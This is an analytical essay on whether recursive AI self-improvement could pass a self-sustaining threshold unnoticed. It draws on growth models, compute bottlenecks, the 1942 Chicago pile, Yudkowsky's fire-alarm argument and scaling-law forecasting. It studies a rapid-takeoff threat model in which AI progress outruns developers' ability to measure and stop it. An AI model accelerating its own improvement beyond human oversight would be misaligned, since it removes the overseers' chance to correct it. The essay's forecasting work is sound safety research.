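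After eight months, the project above the threshold would have software 4.4 times as good as at the start, and the project below it would have software 3.6 times as good. If all of the improvement were in training efficiency, the difference between the projects would be about 1.3 points on the ECI, based on the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. That is little more than the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

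To tell the two projects in the example apart, a developer would have to distinguish a second doubling that takes 3.6 months from one that takes 4.8. Eth and Davidson cite the same 2024 study from which Cunningham and colleagues took their tripling of efficiency, and its 95 per cent interval for the doubling time ran from 5 to 14 months. A developer could measure its own software more precisely than outsiders can, but it would need to do a lot better. The paths would probably be even closer in practice. The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast, but researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which brings both paths nearer to steady exponential growth.

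These numbers also weaken Yudkowsky's argument that steady growth needs a very precise rate of diminishing returns. That is true over a decade, but any r from 0.8 to 1.2 gives something close to steady growth over the first year, when the builders would have to decide what to do.

One policy Eth and Davidson suggest is for companies to commit to not exceeding some pace of software progress, such as five times the recent pace, unless they have taken specific precautions. They estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, so five times that pace would be a doubling every 1.2 months. In the example with r at 1.2, the developer would complete its first doubling at that pace after about 27 months, nine months before the model's curve goes to infinity. With r at 3, the developer would reach that point after nine months, with less than two months left. Some limit would keep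 a real project's progress from becoming infinite, but the warning time shrinks as r rises, and developers don't know the value of r.

A pace limit has the advantage of covering fast progress on either side of the threshold. Eth and Davidson describe a case where r is only 0.9 but full automation is so productive that the first doubling takes three days. Software would double about 30 times in the first year, which they count as five years of progress at today's rate. The second year would bring a year and a half of progress by the same measure, and the third about one year. This project never passes the threshold, but its software doubles far more times in the first year than that of the project in the table with r at 1.2, which doubles between three and four times.

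So the initial speedup matters as well as r. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate progress using both, along with an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. In their simulation, full automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They conclude that an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but is somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

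The upper end of that forecast is unreliable. One of the paper's authors accepted, in a reply to comments, that the distance to the limits is far more uncertain than the simulation assumes, and that a wider range of distances would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

### Whether chips would hold AI researchers back

AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and they need chips to run the experiments. If a developer's chips can run only a hundred useful experiments a month, a thousand times as many AI researchers might choose better experiments, but they would still get only a hundred results a month. Whether this limit stops the acceleration depends on how easily research labour can replace the computing power used for experiments.

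In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace staff with compute, or compute with staff. Using data from four companies, they looked at how the mix of the two changed as their relative prices changed. A firm that can substitute easily should shift heavily towards whichever gets cheaper.

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model when they asked whether a fixed stock of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. In the basic version it would not, because labour and compute were good substitutes and plentiful AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips. In the other version it would, because useful experiments had to grow along with frontier models, so labour and compute had to grow together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill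 and Wu wrote with Cunningham and other economists, calls these findings inconclusive.

In reply to the bottleneck argument, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. They add that small experiments can stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and spend more of their time on prompting and other work that needs few chips.

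The first two replies only work if experiments can stay small. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments of the same size, but the number doesn't change if each one has to be twice as big to be informative. Eth and Davidson concede that if a hypothetical GPT-12 were the frontier, tests on models the size of GPT-3 might reveal very little, and researchers might need something the size of GPT-10. Whitfill and Wu's results also differed depending on the assumption about experiment size.

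A developer could test how well small experiments predict the results of large training runs by recording the predictions before each run and comparing them with the finished model. If the predictions became less accurate as models grew, the bottleneck argument would be more plausible. This test wouldn't determine r, but it would reduce one of the largest sources of uncertainty about it.

Another version of the argument applies even if experiments need little compute. Chips have become more plentiful every year, so researchers have kept reaching new scales, where nobody had yet made the easiest algorithmic discoveries. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the same scales. Eth and Davidson accept that returns might then diminish much more steeply than in the past, and leave the question open.

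In practice, the number and quality of chips wouldn't stay fixed. Forethought describes two further feedback loops, in which AI improves chip technology and expands chip production. Either could drive an intelligence explosion if the software loop were too weak to do so.

### Growth spurts

A project can pass the threshold and still get only a short burst of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think it is a likely result of AI being better at some parts of AI research than others.

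Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same amount of compute, and AI helps to improve only one of them. The costs add up like this:

1 ÷ overall efficiency = 1 ÷ efficiency of process 1 + 1 ÷ efficiency of process 2

When AI makes process 2 twice as efficient, the total cost falls by a quarter, so overall efficiency rises by a third. A tenfold improvement in process 2 raises overall efficiency by 82 per cent, and a hundredfold improvement raises it by 98 per cent. Improving process 2 alone cannot double overall efficiency, because process 1 accounted for half the original cost. The loop may be strong enough to sustain itself early on, but it weakens as the cost of process 2 approaches zero. Progress then stalls unless AI starts helping with process 1 too.

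Cunningham and colleagues also note that some algorithms have little room to improve. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50 per cent efficient, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot.

In Burtsev's model, a finite research frontier has a similar effect across all research. Only so much improvement is available, and further progress gets harder as a project uses it up. The project that raised R to 1.2 by reorganising its testing and review had a hardening of 2. If hardening rose to 2.4, R would fall to exactly 1, and any further rise would put the project back below the threshold, even if its staff made no mistakes.

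Nobody knows how far away the frontier is, but Eth and Davidson argue that it is probably well beyond the first systems that can automate AI research. By their rough estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 calculations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers trained the largest models of early 2025 with close to 10^26. If brains can learn that much with a hundredth of the computation, training methods should have a lot of room to improve. However, the estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out whatever evolution built in before birth.

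During a growth spurt, the feedback is self-sustaining, and accurate measurements would confirm it. But those measurements wouldn't show developers how soon the easy improvements will run out. Developers might recognize a spurt by tracking which kinds of algorithm are improving. For instance, if nearly all the gains come from making existing models run faster, and new architectures arrive no more often than before, a spurt is more likely.

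### Ord's doubts about an explosion

Models like Eth and Davidson's assume that doublings can get shorter without limit. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that their results depend heavily on this assumption. The curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time (the delay in Burtsev's model) shrinks rapidly towards zero.

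If each cycle of self-improvement takes at least a month, there can be no more than twelve in a year. Each cycle produces a finite improvement, so the total for the year is also finite, however large each improvement is. Training runs for frontier models have taken months, and it isn't obvious how that time could fall to zero.

Eth and Davidson anticipated part of this. A developer could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models bigger. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. At 75 per cent, any number fits into eight months. But gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, and Eth and Davidson admit that a project might be unable to keep r above 1 while also shortening every run. Each run would presumably still need some minimum time for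 computing and testing.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. In the usual models, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^p, where A is the AI system's capability and p is a fixed power. (Eth and Davidson's r corresponds to a p of 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is.) If p is above 1, capability always reaches infinity at a finite date. If the rate is proportional to A × log(A), capability still outgrows every exponential eventually, but it remains finite at every date. Economists have mostly missed this possibility because they chose the A^p formula.

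These arguments are convincing that progress can't become infinite, but it could still be extremely fast. If each generation took a month and made the software ten times better, the software would be a trillion times better after a year. A minimum generation time does mean that developers repeatedly have one finished model and haven't yet trained the next. If they test each model before using it for research, they can't go through several generations without a chance to notice the improvement.

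Ord's more practical doubts concern what AI research consists of. Today's systems are good at writing code and at making small changes they can check. That might be enough if AI progress comes mostly from many such changes. But research also involves choosing which experiments to run and occasionally finding an idea that changes the field, and Ord thinks current systems haven't shown they can do this. If those ideas are the bottleneck, faster coding would speed up progress for a while without producing an explosion.

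Ord therefore thinks self-improvement probably won't lead to an intelligence explosion, though he finds the possibility credible and considers even a temporary speedup dangerous. The doubt about conceptual work is reasonable, but it rests on what current systems can do, and those systems are changing quickly. In July 2026 Ord said he couldn't rule out that transformative AI already existed but hadn't been made public, though he thought it unlikely.

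## Historical cases of thresholds and surprises

In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction at about 10 per cent. In 1942, he led the team that built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, and they predicted almost exactly the point at which the reaction would sustain itself. The changes between those two dates are a good guide to what AI developers would need to predict a similar threshold.

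### The Chicago pile

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses fission as its model of a threshold effect. A little more uranium moves k smoothly from just below 1 to just above it. This small change makes the reaction grow instead of die away, although each atom splits as it did before.

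Fermi's team built its reactor in October and November 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field. They stacked layers of graphite bricks, some containing lumps of uranium metal or uranium oxide. In a small pile, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to keep going. Each new layer lowered the share that escaped and so raised k.

Uranium also gives off a few neutrons by itself, and each of them starts a chain. While k is below 1, the chain has a finite average size:

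neutrons per starting neutron = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

This total, called the multiplication, is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. Someone watching only this number would see it climb faster and faster with no obvious end point. Its inverse, 1 − k, is easier to use because it falls to zero at the threshold. A team can plot the inverse as the pile grows and extend the curve to zero.

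Every night the team left indium foil, which neutrons make radioactive, near the centre of the pile, and measured the foil's activity the next morning. Even if the graphite and uranium could only just have sustained a reaction at infinite size, the activity would have risen with the square of the pile's radius. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, therefore divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the activity to get a number that would fall to zero at the threshold.

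| Layers | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ activity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The last column converges on zero at about the 56th layer. The team stopped after the 57th, although they had originally planned a taller pile. Well before this point, they had put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile to hold the reaction down. On 1 December, after the last layer was added, two of the physicists took more measurements and were certain that the reaction would sustain itself without the strips, according to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*. The next day, Fermi was confident enough to send everyone to lunch just before the final step, according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*.

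With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. It rose slowly because a small percentage of the neutrons from fission come out late, and just above the threshold the reaction can't grow without them. An automatic device dropped the safety rods and stopped the reaction at about half a watt.

### What the physicists had that AI developers lack

The physicists had a good theory, but it didn't correctly predict the size at which the pile would become critical. The pile reached that point at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project. By July 1942, measurements on smaller test piles had been good enough for the team to choose a design, as ChemTeam's *The First Atomic File* recounts, but the reproduction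 factors they gave were slightly too low. Fermi estimated the error at 0.003 or 0.004, which is at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded the threshold.

Even the extrapolation needed correcting. A straight line through the readings at layers 15 and 33 reaches zero at about layer 48, a line through layers 33 and 45 at about layer 53, and a line through layers 51 and 54 at about layer 56. The team knew from theory which quantity to measure, and they found the threshold by measuring it repeatedly as they added layers.

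AI research has a similar theory. In the growth model of Cunningham and colleagues, the same formula, 1 ÷ (1 − k), gives the total gain from a small improvement, with their three-factor product in place of k. A developer that could measure this total for successive AI models could plot its inverse and see how fast the inverse was approaching zero. But nobody has tested the theory on a small scale, as the physicists tested theirs, and nobody has a measurement like the foil's. The physicists could also allow for their neutron source, because the uranium in each part of the pile gave off neutrons at a steady rate. An AI project has no such steady source, because it keeps adding staff and chips.

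AI developers have something like the physicists' small steps, since successive models are often only a point or two apart on the ECI. But the physicists could stop between layers for as long as they liked, and any one strip of cadmium could bring the finished pile back below the threshold. A developer normally starts work on the next model before learning much about how the current one affects its research.

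In Burtsev's model, delays in AI research slow the growth just above the threshold, much as the late neutrons did in Chicago. Slow growth made the Chicago experiment safer because the operators had instruments that showed the rise and a rod they could push in. For a developer without such instruments, slow growth mostly makes the crossing harder to notice.

The scientists had predicted the threshold, but they couldn't be sure they would be able to control the reaction, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. They had built the reactor in the middle of a university campus.

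### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is the best-known argument for expecting surprise. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI with roughly the general abilities of a person. The title comes from a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody responded to the smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time.

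Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. AI will produce many impressive results, but people will always be able to argue about what each one means. If a developer had a reading like Fermi's, it might serve as an alarm inside the company, but outsiders would still have to see it and believe it.

The essay also claims that, historically, important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the people who build them. Yudkowsky gives three cases as evidence, and some hold up better than others.

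Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew in 1903. Wright himself later confessed to the forecast, in a remark reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, and added that he had avoided all predictions ever since. He misjudged the timing even though he believed flight was possible. In a letter of May 1900, he had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man".

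The physicist Ernest Rutherford said in 1933 that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was referring to firing protons at atoms with an accelerator, and Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) calls his judgement perfectly reasonable for that method. Yudkowsky describes the remark as being about energy from fission, which nobody discovered until 1938. Reports of Rutherford's exact words differ. The Times reported that he called the process a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", while the broader wording in Today in Science History calls the energy itself "a very poor kind of thing". In the New York Times report, he spoke only of present means and present knowledge.

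Rutherford may not have meant what he said in public. The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, argues that Rutherford saw that neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible weapon, though this is hard to prove. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford concealed his view rather than lacking foresight, and an analyst who relied on his public statements would have misread what he believed.

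Fermi's case is the most relevant because he went on to build the reactor. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. This comes from a story the physicist Leo Szilard told from memory some two decades later. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of If Anyone Builds It, retells how Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when a colleague pressed him, said "10 percent". Fermi answered before anyone at Columbia University, where he worked, had checked whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. By March, he and Szilard had both run the experiment and seen the neutrons. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi said a year later that net power from fission was fifty years off, but admits he has lost the citation, so that second claim shouldn't count for much.

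Szilard's own story supports Yudkowsky better than any of these. *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) describes how he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading about Rutherford's speech. He patented it, including the idea of a critical mass. Nobody had thought about the problem for longer, but after years without finding an element that worked, he wrote to the British Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard about fission, the reaction he had been missing.

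But people remember these cases because the forecasts were wrong. The same physicists also made the opposite mistake in 1939, when Szilard and Fermi believed for a while that uranium in ordinary water would sustain a reaction, until a visiting colleague explained why it wouldn't. People rarely cite that mistake as a lesson about overconfidence. Yudkowsky can show without a fair sample that a builder may say "fifty years" when the answer is two, but he'd need one to support his claims about what happens "very often", and he doesn't offer one.

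In the discussion under the essay, one reader compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the right forecast is 20 more rolls. If progress depends on a discovery that could come at any time, like fission, even a perfect forecaster will be surprised. The pile was different because each layer brought the team measurably closer. The self-sustaining threshold could be like the pile, if the loop strengthens a little with every model, or like the die, if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

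Yudkowsky accepts that Fermi foresaw the reactor three months ahead, since by then he had all of the project's information, while most other people had no idea it was coming. Yudkowsky argues that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the best-informed project, so an outsider's sense of difficulty is poor evidence about when it will happen. This is a strong argument, and it implies that people inside a leading AI project have an advantage over outside analysts, at least if they are measuring the right thing.

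### Human and chimpanzee brains

Yudkowsky and Soares find a threshold in human evolution, which nobody designed. *If Anyone Builds It* uses Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees and adds that human brains grew gradually and have no extra module for engineering. It argues that at some point a small change in the brain led to a huge change in what people could do, and that if this happened with humans, it can probably happen with AI.

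Christiano's objection that evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability affects how big a jump we should expect. The comparison is also hard to apply because nobody knows what the human threshold was. The page suggests communication, abstract concepts, or several abilities that all had to become good enough together. If the cause was language, which lets each generation build on the last, we may learn little about AI from the comparison, because language models had language and a lot of scientific knowledge from the start. If the cause was the last of several necessary abilities, the comparison is more worrying. AI systems might be very good at most parts of research but held back by one weakness, such as poor long-term memory, and fixing it could suddenly make them much better researchers.

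*If Anyone Builds It* grants most of this and concludes that we have no idea how close AI is to such a threshold. The comparison with human evolution can't show whether AI developers would miss a threshold, because nobody was measuring hominid brains at the time. It also isn't an example of the self-improvement loop that matters for AI research, because natural selection was improving the brain, rather than the brain improving itself.

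### How often technologies jump

A larger set of cases might at least show whether big jumps are rare. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in areas from bridge spans to chess programs. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

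AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress, including 39 equal to at least a hundred. Many came from sparse or messy data with no single clear trend, so the researchers judged by eye which jumps clearly broke an established trend. Ten events caused the 14 clear jumps of at least a hundred years, and another five events caused clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years (Grace, 2020).

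Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, contained at least one of the large, clear jumps. That figure is too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions, many from social media, personal contacts and a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and guesses that a third of those would pass the stricter test, or 8 per cent of the 50.

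The results also depend on what one measures and what earlier trend one assumes. Nuclear weapons made about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy per weight of explosive, but there is no clear sign of progress in energy per dollar. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if their growth was already hyperbolic.

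The bigger problem for AI developers is that AI Impacts compared each jump with the earlier trend, not with what the inventors expected. The physicists who built nuclear weapons were trying to make a far more powerful explosive, so they wouldn't have been surprised to beat the trend. A developer could also cross the self-sustaining threshold without any jump, because progress in Burtsev's model speeds up only slowly at first.

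The changes in the rate of progress in the same data are a closer match. The airspeed record rose by about 16 miles per hour a year until 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. The highest known temperature at which a material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the printing press. AI Impacts could identify these changes because it had later data that people at the time lacked.

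None of this gives a probability that an AI project will cross its threshold unseen. Fission and human evolution show that a smooth underlying change can produce a huge change in results, so steady progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that a threshold is far away. But people remember those cases because something dramatic happened. To calculate a rate, someone would need a list of feedback loops that might have become self-sustaining, including all those that fizzled out, with a record of what the builders expected at the time. Nobody has compiled such a list, and AI Impacts' figure of 32 per cent measures something else.

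## Experiments on predicting a new model's abilities

AI developers have an advantage over most of the inventors in those historical cases because they can build small, cheap versions of a new model before paying for the large one. If developers can use the small versions to predict what the large one will be able to do, they could foresee a jump in research ability months ahead. This method works very well for some properties of a model, but much less well for the abilities that would take a project past the self-sustaining threshold.

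### Scaling laws

At each point in its pretraining text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model always gave that token a probability of 25 per cent, the loss would be 1.39. At 50 per cent, it would be 0.69.

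A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers train larger models on more data. The simplest kind uses only training compute, C:

loss = a × C^(−b) + c

The constant c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest shrinks by the same percentage with every tenfold increase in compute, which is about 11 per cent if b is 0.05. A developer trains a series of small models, works out a, b and c from their losses, and extends the curve to the size of model it wants to build. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

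According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results, and the prediction was very close to the actual loss. However, the loss doesn't directly show what the model can do, which is what a developer wants to know.

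### A task with 20 steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model must get all of them right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If the model's accuracy on each step is p, its chance of completing the task is p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 79.4% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 96.6% | 50% |
| 99% | 82% |

The model succeeds 1 per cent of the time when its accuracy per step is about 79 per cent, and 50 per cent of the time when it is about 97 per cent. A model with a 1 per cent success rate has about a 60 per cent chance of solving none of the tasks on a test of 50, so someone who scored only complete tasks might not notice the ability.

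The loss can fall smoothly while the success rate rises. If each step is a single token, the loss per step falls from 0.23 to 0.035 as the success rate rises from 1 to 50 per cent. If that loss halved with every tenfold increase in compute, the rise would take about 540 times as much compute. A developer that tests many sizes of model would see gradual improvement, but one that tests only a few could see what looks like a sudden jump.

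### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models. They collected dozens of examples. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models didn't show the same improvement until 68 billion.

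In another of their examples, developers misjudged their own model. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design of about the same size. Google's PaLM, a much larger model, later scored well above chance without a significant change in architecture.

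In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. They used the same formula as the 20-step example. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only when the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

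Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then gave GPT-3's arithmetic partial credit for each correct digit, and the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under the strict rule that every digit must be correct. The choice of models also mattered, because researchers could use GPT-3 in only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. The three also created jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

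Wei's group had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance, but they pointed out that this didn't show at what size the scores would start to rise. Their objection still holds, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes emergent abilities as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

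Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say explicitly that they aren't claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. The reply also leaves open whether the strict score is the one that matters, and for research it often is. If an AI agent has to diagnose and fix a failing training run, getting 19 steps right and one wrong may leave the run as broken as before. Counting finished research tasks is also a strict score, so a developer's research output could jump even if every underlying skill improved smoothly.

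Developers can sometimes predict a sharp rise in a model's success rate on a task. Accuracy on each step of the task rises more smoothly, so a developer could measure it in small models, extend the curve to the new model, and calculate the success rate for the whole task. This works only if the developer knows the steps and the small models sometimes get them right.

### OpenAI's advance predictions for GPT-4

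OpenAI tested a similar idea on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions. It used a formula much like a scaling law:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are constants that OpenAI fitted to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information from before that training began. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and four others were almost as good. The prediction for the easiest group failed, with GPT-4 doing worse than the curve implied.

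That failure was minor, and the problems that OpenAI left out are a bigger limitation. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when the pass rate is zero, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This excluded any problems that only GPT-4 could solve, which would have been the best evidence of a new ability.

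OpenAI also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task tests whether a model can judge a past decision without being misled by how it turned out. OpenAI doesn't say that it had made a prediction for this task, but anyone who extended the earlier trend would have predicted GPT-4's result wrongly.

### Predictions in 2025 and 2026

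Many tasks have no clear trend to extend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as the loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to extrapolate or showed no trend. Results on a common-sense test followed a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another, although the two studies shared several kinds of training data. The researchers add that better methods might overcome these problems.

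In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer 40 per cent and three wrong answers 20 per cent each gets the question right. If it still gives the right answer 40 per cent but gives one wrong answer 45 per cent, it gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

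Researchers at Apple got better results by predicting scores directly from training compute. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They used essentially the same formula as OpenAI, and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any they had used to fit it. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on school maths problems. On a hard programming test the error was only 1.5 points, but that was 13 per cent of the score.

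Those errors are small, but Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to results at least five points above chance, because lower results were too noisy. So, like OpenAI, they couldn't use the method to predict an ability that their smaller models had barely begun to show.

These forecasts should reach far enough to cover a developer's next model. If training compute grew as fast as the stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, it would take about 19 months to grow by a factor of 6.7 and nearly six years to grow by a factor of 1,000. Frontier developers release new models far more often than that. However, the formulas assume that the developer keeps training models in the same way, and developers keep changing their data and methods. A developer can fit a new curve after each change, but only by first training another set of small models. If AI researchers found better methods every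 few weeks, the old curves would go out of date when the developer most needed them.

Developers can also draw the wrong conclusions from small models that they haven't tuned carefully. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with different hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training. They couldn't find a reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 they found an accurate one that held for models about ten times larger. When they extrapolated further, small sampling errors grew, and separate estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

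Their forecasts are also about loss. Two models with equal losses tend to have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, but this no longer holds if the data change. A developer that improves its training data therefore can't rely on loss to predict what its next model will be able to do.

Forecasts can improve once training has begun. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to predict scores for the rest of a training run from its first 20 per cent. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, even though they had given the formula the model's true future loss. The formula's error was about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones. A developer could use such a forecast to help decide whether to stop a run, but it comes too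 late for deciding whether to start one.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) describes an attempt to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's results on 30 tasks. The model's score on a task varied between copies saved near the end of training, and the researchers suggest that this variation sets a minimum prediction error, even for a perfect formula.

These forecasts mainly cover pretraining. Developers now get much of a model's ability from later stages, such as reinforcement learning, and *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that these stages produce large differences between models with similar training compute. The best-tested forecasting methods therefore account for only part of what makes a model good at research.

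### Tools and settings after training

A finished model can also perform very differently depending on its harness, the software that passes information to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, provides an example. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games, but the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026.

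ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the model had scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

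| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The news site TNW pointed this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and warned against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol was tested on the Standard harness. Astra still scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, so the change of harness doesn't explain all of the improvement over Sol.

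Two OpenAI staff write in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that they "were puzzled" by Sol's low score. From records of the games, they found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history got too long. When they kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its main point about the harness.

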